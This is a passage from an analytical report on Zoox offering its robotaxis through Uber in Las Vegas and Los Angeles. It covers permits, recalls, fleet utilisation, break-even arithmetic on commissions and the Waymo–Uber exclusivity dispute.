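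The 88 days between the state's approval and the launch on 16 November are harder to explain. Uber did not receive a permit on the day of the approval, 20 August, because the authority said it would issue permits once its staff had verified that each company met the conditions. If that took until October or November, regulation accounts for nearly all of the delay, but if it took two weeks, Uber and Zoox must have needed the rest of the time for something else.

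One piece of circumstantial evidence suggests that the permit came late. Uber planned to use the same permit for Motional's vehicles, and Broderick (2026) reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that Motional's driverless rides began on 2 December. Two fleets thus started driverless service on Uber within 16 days of each other, as might be expected if both had been waiting for the permit. But Motional also had to finish its own work before removing its operators, so the timing could be chance.

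The authority also required companies to begin service within 120 days of receiving a permit. Uber could not have received one before 20 August, so its deadline was 18 December at the earliest. The deadline may have encouraged the companies to launch before the end of the year, but it did not require a mid-November launch.

In the weeks after mid-September, practical reasons probably mattered at least as much as the permit. Zoox was still extending its service area, and the companies had to connect two apps that had never worked together.

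### Two California agencies and the Los Angeles timetable

Zoox's service in Los Angeles is at roughly the stage its Las Vegas service was at before September 2025. Hall (2026) reported in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* on 25 November 2026 that Zoox had begun operating its robotaxi in Santa Monica, just west of Los Angeles. The first passengers are employees, and Zoox plans to open a public waiting list before the end of the year, ahead of the paid service and Uber rides due in 2027.

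NHTSA's federal exemption already allows Zoox to charge fares in California, but the company still lacks the state's permission. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may run driverless vehicles on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers in them and charge for the ride. Both agencies treat trials and commercial service separately.

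In its letter to the commission, Zoox says its permit is for the driverless pilot programme, which allows it to carry members of the public but not charge them. InsideEVs reported in July 2026 that Zoox would need commercial permits from both agencies to charge for rides. It had neither at that point.

From 31 July 2026, federal rules no longer prevented Zoox from charging passengers in San Francisco, but its rides there were still free in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). In Las Vegas, Zoox had started charging within ten days of the federal change.

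The same two agencies regulate robotaxis in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so the first paid Zoox ride in San Francisco would be a useful sign for Los Angeles. If Zoox is still giving free rides in San Francisco in the spring of 2027, it will look unlikely to launch on Uber in Los Angeles by the middle of that year. Zoox may also need NHTSA to widen its operating authorisation as it expands within Los Angeles.

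Federal decisions can also create more work for Zoox in California. When Zoox asked the commission in December 2024 for an exemption from some of its rules on passenger vehicles, it relied on its claim that the robotaxi met every federal standard. Zoox could no longer make that claim after NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption, so in August 2025 it sent the commission an updated request based on the federal exemption.

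### The fire scene in Las Vegas

All of these permissions depend on the vehicles behaving safely. Zoox had a serious problem only weeks before it began charging fares, when one of its robotaxis drove into heavy smoke at an active emergency scene in Las Vegas in June 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*).

On 8 July Morrison wrote an open letter to the industry about what he called "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because they might not detect heavy smoke. It could fix the fault with a software update.

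The demonstration exemption had already barred Zoox from operating in heavy smoke, but this robotaxi had trouble recognising the smoke it was supposed to avoid. Zoox had also given NHTSA an emergency response guide and training material for first responders in January, as part of its petition. These documents can help firefighters deal with a stationary Zoox, but they don't improve its ability to detect a fire.

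NHTSA still granted the commercial exemption later in July. It presumably judged that the update had fixed the fault, or that its new powers would let the agency act quickly if it returned. Morrison told Reuters that the agency could "pull the exemption if we see major safety issues". On 10 August, the day paid rides began, Evans discussed the incident on television and said that autonomous vehicles need regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*).

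The recall came before Zoox had a paid service to interrupt, and four months before Uber's customers could ride. An earlier recall gives a better idea of what an interruption would look like. In May 2025, according to EVMagz, Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after an unoccupied robotaxi and a passenger car collided in Las Vegas. The software had wrongly predicted the path of a car approaching slowly from the side. Zoox paused operations while it prepared an update. The recall covered more vehicles than Zoox has in its robotaxi fleet, presumably because it included the ordinary cars that Zoox used for testing.

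If Zoox paused its fleet like this now, it would be unable to sell rides through either its own app or Uber, because its robotaxis share the same driving software and the same vehicles serve both apps. Zoox app users would have nothing to book. Customers who ordered an UberX would still get a car with a human driver, or perhaps a Motional robotaxi, and might not know about the pause.

A hotel has the same problem if a fire inspector closes its building. It can't sell rooms on its own website or through a booking site, while the booking site sends guests to other hotels. Listing on Uber gives Zoox more customers but doesn't protect its income when its vehicles can't run.

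A problem with Uber's permit would be less damaging. If Nevada suspended Aviari for failing to file reports, for example, Zoox could keep selling rides through its own app under its own permit. Zoox would not have this fallback in any city where it relied on Uber for all its bookings.

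## Utilisation and the economic case for listing on Uber

Singh describes two problems that every robotaxi company has to solve. It has to teach a machine to drive, and then it has to find enough paying passengers to keep a very expensive vehicle moving. Listing on Uber addresses the second problem, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. Zoox pays most of the cost of a robotaxi whether or not the vehicle carries anyone.
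2. Zoox's vehicles have idle time in which they could carry more riders.
3. Uber brings riders whom the Zoox app does not reach.
4. The income from those riders exceeds the commission, including the commission on trips that Zoox would have sold anyway.

If all four assumptions are true, Zoox earns more by offering rides on both Uber and its own app than on its own app alone. The evidence on fixed costs is good, but the rest of the argument depends on figures that Zoox and Uber have mostly kept private.

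### Paying for a parked robotaxi

Uber pays nothing for a human driver who stays at home on a quiet day, but Zoox has to pay for an idle vehicle, its insurance, the depot and the remote assistants who must always be on duty. *Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits*, a June 2026 report from the Eno Center for Transportation, a US transport research group, argues that these high fixed costs make the economics of robotaxis quite different from those of ride-hailing with human drivers.

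This argument predates Zoox's first commercial ride. The Christensen Institute's *The Race for Autonomous Ride Hailing* (2019) predicted that most people could not afford a self-driving car, but that a fleet owner could spread the cost over many riders and charge a price they would pay. It also asked whether companies such as Waymo should start their own services to compete with Uber and Lyft.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a robotaxi costs $120 a day before it carries anyone, and each trip adds $4 for electricity, cleaning and wear. With 10 trips a day, the average cost is $16 a trip, so Zoox would lose money on a $15 fare. The average falls to $10 with 20 trips and $8 with 30.

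Zoox does not publish its costs. Levinson told Fortune (2025) in December that the business was "pretty expensive", but that over the next few years a robotaxi would bring in "quite a bit more" than it cost to run. He expected it to take at least several more years for Zoox's revenue to matter to Amazon.

The costs are fixed only for vehicles that Zoox has already built. It can choose not to build another hundred robotaxis if it can't find riders for them. Uber's customers therefore have to cover only the extra $4 a trip when they fill an existing vehicle, but much more if Zoox builds vehicles to serve them.

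### How busy Zoox's vehicles were

Zoox does not appear to have published trips per vehicle, waiting times or app downloads for Las Vegas, but its public totals allow a rough estimate of vehicle use. Axios reported in August 2026 that Zoox's robotaxis had driven more than 3 million miles and carried nearly 1 million riders in the 11 months since the Las Vegas opening. Zoox had about 50 vehicles at the start of that period and 105 near the end. If it had 75 on average, each drove about 120 miles and carried about 40 riders a day.

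At an average of 12 miles an hour, a reasonable guess for city traffic, 120 miles takes ten hours. Zoox's Las Vegas service runs 21 hours a day, so the vehicles seem to have stood still for about half their service hours, although they spent some of that time charging. They also drove part of the 120 miles without passengers, on test drives or on the way to a pickup. S&P Global (2026) expects every robotaxi to lose some time between fares and to face hours when few people want to travel.

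Forty riders a day means about 20 trips if people usually travelled in pairs. The Next Web's *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* reported nearly 1 million rides, which would mean 40 trips a day. That is more than even Uber says robotaxis usually complete on its network, so Axios' count of riders is easier to believe.

This is fair evidence that Zoox's vehicles had idle time, especially since those rides were free. Some riders will not have come back once Zoox began charging on 10 August, so the vehicles may well have been idle more in the autumn than in the summer. But Zoox signed the deal in March, so a fall in demand after August cannot have been the reason for it.

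A daily average also doesn't show shortages during the busiest hours. A fleet can be idle for half the day and still have too few vehicles at 10 p.m. on a Friday.

### Riders who already have Uber

Uber has more customers than Zoox. secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of a company filing, gives 215 million monthly active consumers in the third quarter. That figure is worldwide and includes people who only order food, so it is a poor guide to how many riders Uber has in Las Vegas.

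Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that more than half of eligible consumers in its dense US markets had used Uber in the past 12 months. Khosrowshahi said in Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that around 40% of its US riders take trips outside their home city. Many visitors to Las Vegas must therefore arrive with the Uber app installed and their payment details saved.

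Uber will match most of these people with human drivers, and some with Motional robotaxis instead of Zoox's. In March, Uber listed Resorts World and Downtown among Motional's first pickup areas, and Zoox serves both. The two fleets compete for customers there who would accept any robotaxi.

Not every Uber customer is new to Zoox. A tourist who would never have installed the Zoox app brings a new trip, but a resident who has both apps may use Uber to book a trip that Zoox would otherwise have sold through its own app (a diverted trip). Zoox's waiting list of about 500,000 people suggests that many of its most likely customers found it without Uber.

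Neither company has said what share of Zoox's Uber trips would otherwise have been booked in Zoox's own app. If its contract allows, Zoox could measure this by taking its vehicles off Uber during randomly chosen hours and comparing bookings in its own app with those from the hours when they are on Uber. If the app received just as many bookings in both cases, Uber would be diverting few trips from it.

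### Zoox's fares and Uber's

Prices affect how many riders switch. Zoox has not published the rates behind its fares, and it declined to give Bloomberg further details, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026). KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, reported that riders see the full price before they book.

Zoox's comparison with the "comfort" tier suggests a premium of about 20% to 40% over a standard ride, but the premium on a particular trip can fall well outside that range. For one journey, Uber quoted a Carscoops writer in Detroit $52 for UberX and $81 for Comfort, a difference of 56%. Lyft's standard and comfort prices for the same journey differed by 10%.

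Tips narrow the price gap between a Zoox and a human-driven UberX. A $15 UberX with a 20% tip costs $18, about the same as a Zoox at the low end of the estimate. But a customer who orders an UberX and gets a Zoox has no driver to tip, so booking through the Zoox app would still cost her more.

A resident who knows that a Zoox ride is cheaper on Uber has a reason to try Uber first. But Uber won't let her choose the vehicle, so if she has friends visiting who want to sit facing one another, she will probably pay more in the Zoox app to be sure of getting a Zoox. The lower price therefore diverts only some of Zoox's customers to Uber.

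### The break-even rule

Listing on Uber can be profitable for Zoox even if some riders switch from Zoox's own app, as long as Uber brings enough new trips. Let *p* be the fare, *t* the commission rate and *c* the cost of providing one more trip, and suppose for now that both apps charge the same fare.

A new trip from Uber adds *p*(1 − *t*) − *c* to Zoox's income. A diverted trip loses *tp*, because Zoox would have made the same trip anyway and kept the whole fare. If *d* is the diverted share of Uber trips, the average gain per trip is

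(1 − *d*)[*p*(1 − *t*) − *c*] − *d* × *tp*

which is positive when

*d* < 1 − *tp*/(*p* − *c*).

Uber's commission on Zoox trips is undisclosed, so this example uses invented numbers: a 25% commission, a $15 fare and a cost of $4 per trip. Each new trip then adds $7.25, while each trip diverted from Zoox's own app loses the $3.75 commission. Zoox breaks even when about 66% of its Uber trips are diverted.

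If a robotaxi makes eight Uber trips a day and two of them are diverted, Zoox gains $7.25 on each of the other six and loses $3.75 on each diverted trip, so it is $36 a day better off. If all eight are diverted, it is $30 a day worse off, even though the vehicle makes the same number of Uber trips.

The two apps probably don't charge the same fare, however, and that makes the rule too generous. Suppose Zoox would have charged $19.50 in its own app, which is 30% more than the UberX price. A diverted trip now loses $8.25, because Zoox receives $11.25 from Uber for a ride it could have sold for $19.50. If *q* is the fare in Zoox's own app, the condition becomes

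*d* < [*p*(1 − *t*) − *c*]/(*q* − *c*)

and break-even falls to about 47%. Eight Uber trips with two diverted add $27 a day, and with all eight diverted they lose $66.

The table shows the diverted share at which Zoox breaks even under three possible commissions, assuming a $15 fare on Uber and the same $4 cost.

| Commission | Zoox app also charges $15 | Zoox app charges $19.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 56% |
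| 25% | 66% | 47% |
| 40% | 45% | 32% |

The difference in fares matters about as much as the commission. A 25% commission with unequal fares leaves Zoox in almost the same position as a 40% commission with equal fares. Uber may have agreed to pay Zoox more than a share of the UberX fare, in which case the right-hand column is too pessimistic.

A trip by a tourist without the Zoox app is profitable in every row, because a new trip adds $5 even at a 40% commission. The deal loses money only if a large share of Uber's riders would otherwise have booked with Zoox directly. That share is probably below half because Las Vegas has so many visitors, but this is a judgement, as nobody has published a measurement.

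Zoox could instead try to fill its empty vehicles with discounts. Suppose its app sells 45 trips at $15 in a quiet hour, and it cuts the price by 25%. It would lose $3.75 on each trip, or about $169 in total, and would need 24 extra trips netting $7.25 each to recover that. On Uber, it would lose the $3.75 only on customers who switch from its own app. However, a discount would keep the new riders in Zoox's app, which may be worth something later.

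### Uber's claims about busy robotaxis

Uber says its network keeps robotaxis busier than their owners could on their own. In its February remarks, it estimated that robotaxis on Uber in Austin and Atlanta make about 30% more trips per vehicle per day than those in other major robotaxi markets, and more than twice as many as those in Los Angeles. It also said that waiting times in the two cities are about 25% shorter than in the other markets. In August, Khosrowshahi told investors that the number of trips a vehicle on Uber makes per day is often between the mid-20s and the low 30s.

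Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*, an AI-generated summary of an investor conference in late 2025, quotes Uber as describing Waymo's cars on its app as "busier than 99.9% of Uber drivers". Even if the quotation is accurate, this is easy for a robotaxi to achieve, because many drivers work only a few hours a week and a robotaxi can be on the road for most of the day.

Uber has an interest in these claims because it wants robotaxi companies to list with it, and its investors worry that those companies won't need to. Uber presented the February figures as corrections to investors' "misconceptions" about how robotaxis would affect its business, and it has not published the underlying data.

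The comparison with Los Angeles is also less impressive than it appears. Uber estimates that a robotaxi in Los Angeles makes about half as many trips a day as one in San Francisco, so twice the Los Angeles figure is roughly what robotaxi companies in San Francisco reached through their own apps. Partners' vehicles in Austin and Atlanta may be busier than that, but "more than twice" does not show that they are.

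Trips per vehicle also vary between cities for reasons other than who takes the bookings. A small fleet in a busy area will make many trips per vehicle, and so will a fleet whose customers make short trips. A vehicle is busy for five hours whether it makes 30 trips of 10 minutes or 15 trips of 20 minutes. To test the effect of Uber fairly, a company would list some of its vehicles there and keep others off it, in the same city during the same weeks.

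Uber's figures on demand are more persuasive because Uber can observe demand directly and the pattern fits most people's experience of looking for a taxi on a Saturday night. In Austin, demand on a typical Monday is about 45% of Saturday's, and demand in the quietest part of a day is only about 5% of the weekly peak. Uber says robotaxi services in San Francisco that use their own apps turn customers away at peak times and are "starving for demand" in the quieter hours, when their operators have been spending more on promotions. Average waits for those vehicles were at least 25% longer than for Uber.

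Human drivers deal with this variation by working when there is money to earn. The Eno Center for Transportation therefore favours a hybrid network, in which robotaxis serve the constant demand and human drivers cover the peaks. A hybrid network appeals to Zoox because Uber always has some requests, even on a Monday, and a small fleet needs only a few of them.

### What economic models find

Several economists have modelled markets where robotaxis and human drivers carry the same kinds of passengers. Their results support parts of Uber's argument but also show a way it could fail.

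*Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) models a fixed fleet of autonomous vehicles and a flexible pool of human drivers serving uncertain demand. Dispatch becomes more efficient with scale. If ten cars on the Strip belong to one pool, the nearest is likely to be closer to a given passenger than if two apps can each send only five, so cars in the shared pool spend less time driving empty.

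The paper compares a common dispatch platform with separate platforms, and a single robotaxi supplier with competing suppliers. Only a common platform guarantees lower prices than a market with human drivers alone. In the extreme case, prices are higher than they would be without robotaxis because the platforms are separate, one supplier has a monopoly on robotaxis, and human drivers readily enter or leave the market. The paper lists van Ryzin's affiliation as Amazon, Zoox's parent company.

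Shorter empty drives would help Zoox as well as its passengers. But the model's main result is about rider prices, and a robotaxi company might be happy with the higher prices that separate platforms can produce. The model therefore gives regulators a stronger reason to welcome listings than it gives Zoox to list on Uber.

*Evolution of Ride Services*, by Noh, Tunca and Xu, examines a question closer to Zoox's by modelling competition between a ride-hailing platform with human drivers and a robotaxi company that runs its own service. In many of the larger markets considered, the platform attracts more customers, earns higher profits and has shorter delays, even when its costs are higher. This would give a company in Zoox's position good reason to join the platform, particularly in a market as large as Los Angeles. But the model treats the two businesses as rivals and does not estimate what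 the robotaxi company would earn as a partner.

The warning comes from Freund, Lobel and Zhao, in *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*. They compare four arrangements:

- an open platform, where a robotaxi supplier and human drivers both bring their own vehicles
- a service that the robotaxi supplier runs without human drivers
- a platform that leases robotaxis
- a single company that supplies the vehicles and runs the platform

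Like Uber, the paper starts from the high cost of the vehicles and the need to keep them busy. It finds that any platform that also depends on human drivers has a reason to leave robotaxis underused. The platform needs drivers at peak times, and they will leave if they get too few trips, so it gives them some trips that a robotaxi could have taken. A supplier that expects this has less reason to provide vehicles, and the open platform can perform arbitrarily worse than a single integrated company.

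If the model holds in Las Vegas, Uber may send Zoox few riders at the hours when Zoox most needs them. On a quiet Monday afternoon, Zoox has vehicles to spare, but human drivers are short of work too. If Uber gives the few requests to the drivers so that they keep working for Uber until the weekend, Zoox's vehicles will stay parked.

As a remedy, Freund and colleagues propose a usage commitment, in which the platform promises to use the supplier's vehicles a certain amount. They find that with this commitment, an open platform can be more efficient than either leasing or a service with robotaxis alone. Neither Zoox nor Uber has announced such a commitment. Uber reported that both the number of human drivers and their average hourly earnings rose in Austin and Atlanta, but this doesn't show whether Uber protected the drivers' trips at the robotaxis' expense.

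The effect is probably small in Las Vegas for now. A few dozen Zoox vehicles can't take enough trips to push many drivers out of ride-hailing, so Uber has little need to protect its drivers from them. It would have more reason to if Zoox had a thousand vehicles there.

*Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Siddiq and Taylor, 2022) examines, from Uber's side, whether competing platforms gain or lose when they get access to autonomous vehicles. In its model, each platform chooses its prices, its drivers' wages and the size of its autonomous fleet. Uber does not choose the size of Zoox's fleet, so the results carry over less easily to this deal. The UCLA Anderson Review takes from the work that the best way to encourage adoption of these vehicles is to make them cheaper, which fits the argument about fixed costs.

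None of these papers focuses on a company that uses the same vehicles for its own app and a rival platform. This gap matters most for Freund and colleagues' warning, because a Zoox vehicle that Uber leaves idle can still take a booking from Zoox's own customers.

### If the vehicles are already full

The main objection to the deal is that Zoox may have no spare robotaxis when Uber has the most customers. Zoox has only about a hundred robotaxis across several cities, and its waiting list was far longer than they could serve quickly. On a busy evening, each Uber passenger may displace someone who would have paid more in the Zoox app.

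The break-even rule already counts an Uber trip as diverted if the fleet is full and a Zoox customer gives up because an Uber passenger has the vehicle. The Uber trip has replaced one Zoox would have sold, even though the two passengers are different people. If every Zoox were full all day, every Uber trip would be diverted and the listing could only lose money.

Listing on Uber can help Zoox fill its vehicles when demand on its own app is below its peak. Suppose its Las Vegas vehicles can make 80 trips an hour, and its app gets 100 requests during a busy hour on Saturday but only 45 during the same hour on Monday, the ratio Uber reports for Austin. On Monday, Zoox has room for 35 more trips. If fares are equal and Uber takes a 25% commission, filling that room through Uber adds about $254. On Saturday, giving 20 of its 80 trips to Uber costs Zoox $75, and it still turns customers away.

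Zoox would therefore do best to offer Uber many vehicles on Monday and few or none on Saturday. Whether it can depends on terms the companies have not published. Uber would prefer the opposite, since it has plenty of human drivers on Monday and needs more cars on Saturday. A compromise that gives Uber some vehicles at the weekend could still leave Zoox better off, because the Monday gain in this example is more than three times the Saturday loss.

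Las Vegas's weekly pattern won't match Austin's exactly, because conventions can fill hotels on weekdays and the casinos are busy late at night. But the estimate of about ten hours' driving in a 21-hour service day makes it hard to believe that Zoox's fleet was always full, even when rides were free.

If Zoox had 50 robotaxis in Las Vegas and each gained $36 a day from Uber, as in the illustration, the deal would bring in $1,800 a day, or about $657,000 a year. That would hardly matter to Amazon, and it would be a poor return on the work of connecting the two apps if Zoox planned to keep its fleet this small.

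The case for listing on Uber is much stronger if Zoox's fleet grows. Federal rules now let Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and that many robotaxis would need 62,500 trips a day to average 25 each. On the same rough assumptions as before, Zoox's free service averaged about 1,500 trips a day. If Zoox waited until it had thousands of vehicles before looking for passengers, it would have to pay for many of them to stand idle. Listing now lets Zoox learn how Uber's customers use its vehicles while mistakes still cost little.

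Growth also raises the amount Uber's customers have to contribute. In the earlier illustration, a robotaxi cost $120 a day before it carried anyone, and each new Uber trip added $7.25. A vehicle built mainly to serve new riders from Uber would need 17 such trips a day to cover that cost. This is well below the numbers Khosrowshahi gave investors in August, but Zoox would have to build the vehicle first and then rely on Uber to keep sending trips.

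## Exclusivity, dual listing and control of the customer

The break-even rule for listing on Uber applies to each trip separately, but a rider who enjoys her first robotaxi trip may want another. She will probably buy it from the company whose app she opens next. A company that takes bookings in its own app controls the price, the data, the choice of trips, the first impression and the chance of a repeat booking.

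### What Zoox keeps, shares and loses

| | Booked in the Zoox app | Booked on Uber | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Zoox sets it | Uber sets it | What Zoox receives for the trip |
| Data | Zoox has the driving data and the customer's account | Zoox has the driving data, Uber has the account | Whether Uber passes on any customer data |
| Choice of trips | Zoox decides | Uber decides which requests to offer | Whether Zoox can refuse a request or hold vehicles back at busy times |
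| First impression | Zoox designs the app and the cabin | Uber's app introduces the vehicle, Zoox provides the ride | How many riders decline |
| Repeat booking | Zoox can contact the rider | Uber can contact the rider | Whether Zoox may promote its own app in the cabin |

Zoox does not set the fare when someone orders an UberX, so it cannot lower the price on a slow day or offer a discount to returning riders. Its contract with Uber might also restrict fares in the Zoox app, as some booking sites have barred hotels from offering lower prices on their own websites. Nobody has reported such a clause, and it would make little difference while Zoox charges more in its own app than an UberX costs.

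Zoox's sensors record the same streets and driving whichever app takes the booking, so an Uber trip is just as useful for improving its driving system. But Zoox can't see what Uber's customers do before and after the ride. If 200 people a day look for a ride from the Strip to a hospital that Zoox doesn't serve, the company whose app they use learns where a new stop would be profitable. Uber could share counts like this without naming anyone, but neither company has said whether it does.

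Zoox probably loses the least control over the rider's first impression. Someone who ordered an UberX first learns about the vehicle from Uber, but she will tell her friends about the seats and the ride, which Zoox controls.

Repeat bookings matter most for income. On the invented figures used earlier (a $15 UberX fare, a 25% commission, a $19.50 fare in the Zoox app and a cost of $4 a trip), Zoox makes $7.25 on a trip booked through Uber and $15.50 on one booked in its own app. If 100 people try a Zoox through Uber, and ten of them install the Zoox app and take three more trips each, Zoox makes $465 on those 30 trips, on top of the $725 from the first 100.

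Riders can also move from the Zoox app to Uber. A resident who takes five trips a month in the Zoox app might start ordering UberX instead, and Uber might send her a Zoox for one trip in five. Zoox's monthly earnings from her would fall from $77.50 to $7.25, with the other four trips going to other cars. Zoox would need about ten new trips from Uber each month to make up the difference. The break-even rule leaves out most of this loss because it covers only trips that a Zoox still makes.

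### Waymo on Uber, from Phoenix to Atlanta

Waymo's experience is the best test of how much this control is worth, because it has listed its cars on Uber both where riders could also use Waymo's own app and where they could not.

Waymo accused Uber of stealing its trade secrets, and the two companies settled for $245 million, according to Fortune (2025). In 2023 they agreed to work together in Phoenix, where Waymo had sold rides through its own app since 2020. Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026) reported that Waymo put only part of its local fleet on Uber. An Uber spokesperson described "just over a dozen vehicles dedicated to the program". The cars carried passengers and, until May 2025, delivered food.

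In September 2024 Waymo and Uber announced a larger partnership in Austin and Atlanta. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis coming to Austin and Atlanta next year via Uber app* presented the deal as a sign that the former rivals were growing closer. Khosrowshahi was already arguing that robotaxi companies gain from working with Uber, and told a conference that week that it offered "high utilization" of expensive fleets, Fortune (2024) reported.

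Waymo rides on Uber began in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta that June. When the Austin service opened, Waymo was selling rides through its own app in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles (Fortune, 2025), but it agreed that riders in Austin and Atlanta could book its cars only on Uber. Riders there also unlocked the doors, started the trip and reached customer support through Uber's app, according to RTTNews, so a regular passenger never needed a Waymo account.

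RTTNews reported that the Austin fleet had 100 vehicles when the Atlanta service opened. By April 2026 the fleet had grown to 300, and the area open to riders had expanded from 40 to 130 square miles in a year, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). Shweta Shrivastava, a senior product director at Waymo, told Axios that her company was "partnering very well with Uber".

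But Waymo added no more cities to the partnership. It launched its own app in six cities beyond San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the Phoenix programme ended in May 2026. *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026) reports that the public found out on 29 June, after riders noticed that the cars had gone. Some reports therefore put the end in late June.

Waymo and Uber both described their Phoenix partnership as a pilot. Waymo called it "productive" and moved the cars back into its own fleet, where they are used for its app, DoorDash deliveries and a public transit deal with Via. Uber said it would announce a different robotaxi partner in the city. The contract had expired, and neither has said which of them decided against renewing it.

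### January or May 2028?

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Waymo was considering leaving Uber altogether. Accounts of that report give either January 2028 or May 2028 as the date of the break, but the two dates refer to different events.

Waymo has given notice that it will open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, "alongside their existing deployment with Uber", according to an Uber spokesperson quoted in Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. The spokesperson said the vehicles already on Uber will stay there until at least May 2028, when the current contract ends. Uber's exclusivity therefore ends about four months before the contract does, and during that time riders can book a Waymo through either app.

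The Financial Times' account, as summarised in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* (Vimal, 2026), is consistent with this. Waymo has not ruled out a complete separation after May, but it could also sign a new contract that lets it keep its own app.

### What the two companies complained about

Most of what is publicly known about the dispute comes only from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, so the details are less certain than the dates.

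Waymo complained about dirty vehicles and poor routing. Uber oversees the fleets in Austin and Atlanta with a partner, Avomo, so cleaning was Uber's responsibility. Waymo's software does the driving, so "routing" presumably means where Uber sent the cars between trips. In May 2026 dozens of Waymo vehicles blocked a cul-de-sac in Atlanta, and the newspaper's sources said Uber had routed them there.

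Uber complained that it was limited in how it could deploy Waymo's cars and that they became unavailable in bad weather. It also objected to what Milwaukee Sun's *Waymo may end Uber robotaxi alliance, FT reports* quotes as "unsustainable financial terms". In December 2025 Uber contacted Waymo after Waymo vehicles drove past stopped school buses in Austin.

Waymo and Uber each objected to the other's work. Uber was responsible for cleaning the cars and Waymo for how they drove, including whether they stopped for school buses, but a passenger who had a bad ride might blame either company. Zoox avoids part of this problem by looking after its own vehicles. It should still expect Uber's complaint about the weather, because its federal exemption forbids it to operate in bad weather, though Las Vegas and Los Angeles have fewer wet days than Atlanta.

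Uber and Waymo also lobbied for different laws. IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, says Uber proposed that human drivers should provide at least 85% of trips on platforms offering robotaxis during a three-year pilot in New Jersey. Waymo's app has no human drivers, so Waymo could not meet such a rule alone. The summary also says Waymo favoured high licence fees for new robotaxi operators.

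Either policy would hurt a company like Zoox. A quota for human drivers would keep Zoox's own app out of the state, and a high fee would be harder on a company with a hundred vehicles than on one with thousands. Uber denied that it was "anti-AV" and said that networks combining robotaxis and human drivers bring the technology to consumers sooner.

The best-known complaint came in November 2026, when Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that people who book through Uber might get a Waymo or a human-driven car. She called this "a little bit of a crapshoot", according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*. She also said Waymo valued a direct relationship with riders and had heard from customers in Austin and Atlanta.

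Mawakana was promoting Waymo's app, but her description is accurate. It applies even more strongly in Las Vegas, where Broderick reported that Uber's customers can also get a driverless Motional car. Someone who wants a Zoox there can open the Zoox app, but riders in Austin and Atlanta who want to be sure of a Waymo will not be able to book through Waymo's own app until 2028.

### What exclusivity gave each company

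Exclusivity bound both Waymo and Uber. Uber's spokesperson said that ending it would "allow us to launch with other AV providers in those cities". So Waymo couldn't sell rides directly in Austin or Atlanta, and in return it didn't have to share Uber's customers there with another robotaxi company. Popa (2026), in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*, also treats the change as freeing both companies.

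In Las Vegas, Zoox kept its own app but got no protection from competitors such as Motional. Uber may also do less for a fleet that riders can book elsewhere. It took responsibility for the depots in Austin and Atlanta but provides no maintenance in Las Vegas.

Whether exclusivity is worthwhile depends on how well riders know the robotaxi company. Suppose a company in a new city makes 100 trips a day on Uber at $15 each, with a 25% commission. If only 20 of those riders would have found its own app, it pays $75 a day in commission on trips it could have sold directly. That may be a fair price for the other 80 riders and the help with cleaning. If the company is famous three years later and 70 of the 100 riders would have booked directly, the same contract costs it $262.50 a day on those trips.

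This may explain most of Waymo's change of mind. Mawakana said Waymo first turned to Uber to reach a broad range of riders. By the time Waymo can open its own app in Austin, Uber will have been introducing people there to Waymo's cars for nearly three years, and many of them will be ready to book directly with Waymo.

Dual listing adapts better to a change like this because riders who come to know the company can move to its own app one at a time, without waiting for a contract to expire. The drawback is that they can also move back.

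### Is Zoox repeating Waymo's mistake?

A critic of the Zoox deal could argue that direct customers are worth more than Uber's, and that people who discover a robotaxi through Uber keep booking through Uber. The critic could add that Waymo handed its customers in two cities to Uber and came to regret it, and that Zoox will regret making the same kind of deal.

Customers who book directly are almost certainly worth more to Zoox than those who book through Uber, because Zoox avoids the commission, sets the fare and doesn't lose the next trip to one of Uber's human drivers.

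The claim that people stay with Uber is plausible, because most people keep using an app that works. But neither Waymo nor Uber has published figures on how many riders later booked directly. Rider habits matter less in Las Vegas, because visitors from cities without Zoox can't keep using it when they go home. They matter much more in Los Angeles, where residents could take hundreds of trips a year.

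The claim that Waymo regrets its deal with Uber is the weakest part of the argument. The deal let Waymo enter two cities without building up a customer base or running the depots itself, and its Austin fleet tripled within about a year. Waymo's plan to open its own app as soon as its contract allows shows that it wants direct customers now, but not that it was wrong to do without them in 2025.

Exclusivity did have a drawback for Waymo, however. Riders have been complaining about the lottery since before Waymo could act, and Waymo gave notice about 17 months before it can open its app. If the dirty cars and the blocked cul-de-sac damaged its reputation in Atlanta, Waymo had no other way to sell rides there while it argued with Uber.

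Zoox is not exclusive to Uber, which is the obvious objection to the claim that it has made the same kind of deal. Customers can book directly with Zoox today, and it can send them to its own app if the partnership goes badly. In this respect, Zoox already has the position in Las Vegas that Waymo hopes to reach in Austin in 2028.

### Does Phoenix weaken that answer?

Waymo had its own app in Phoenix throughout its partnership with Uber, and its cars still left Uber. Dual listing may therefore not solve the problem.

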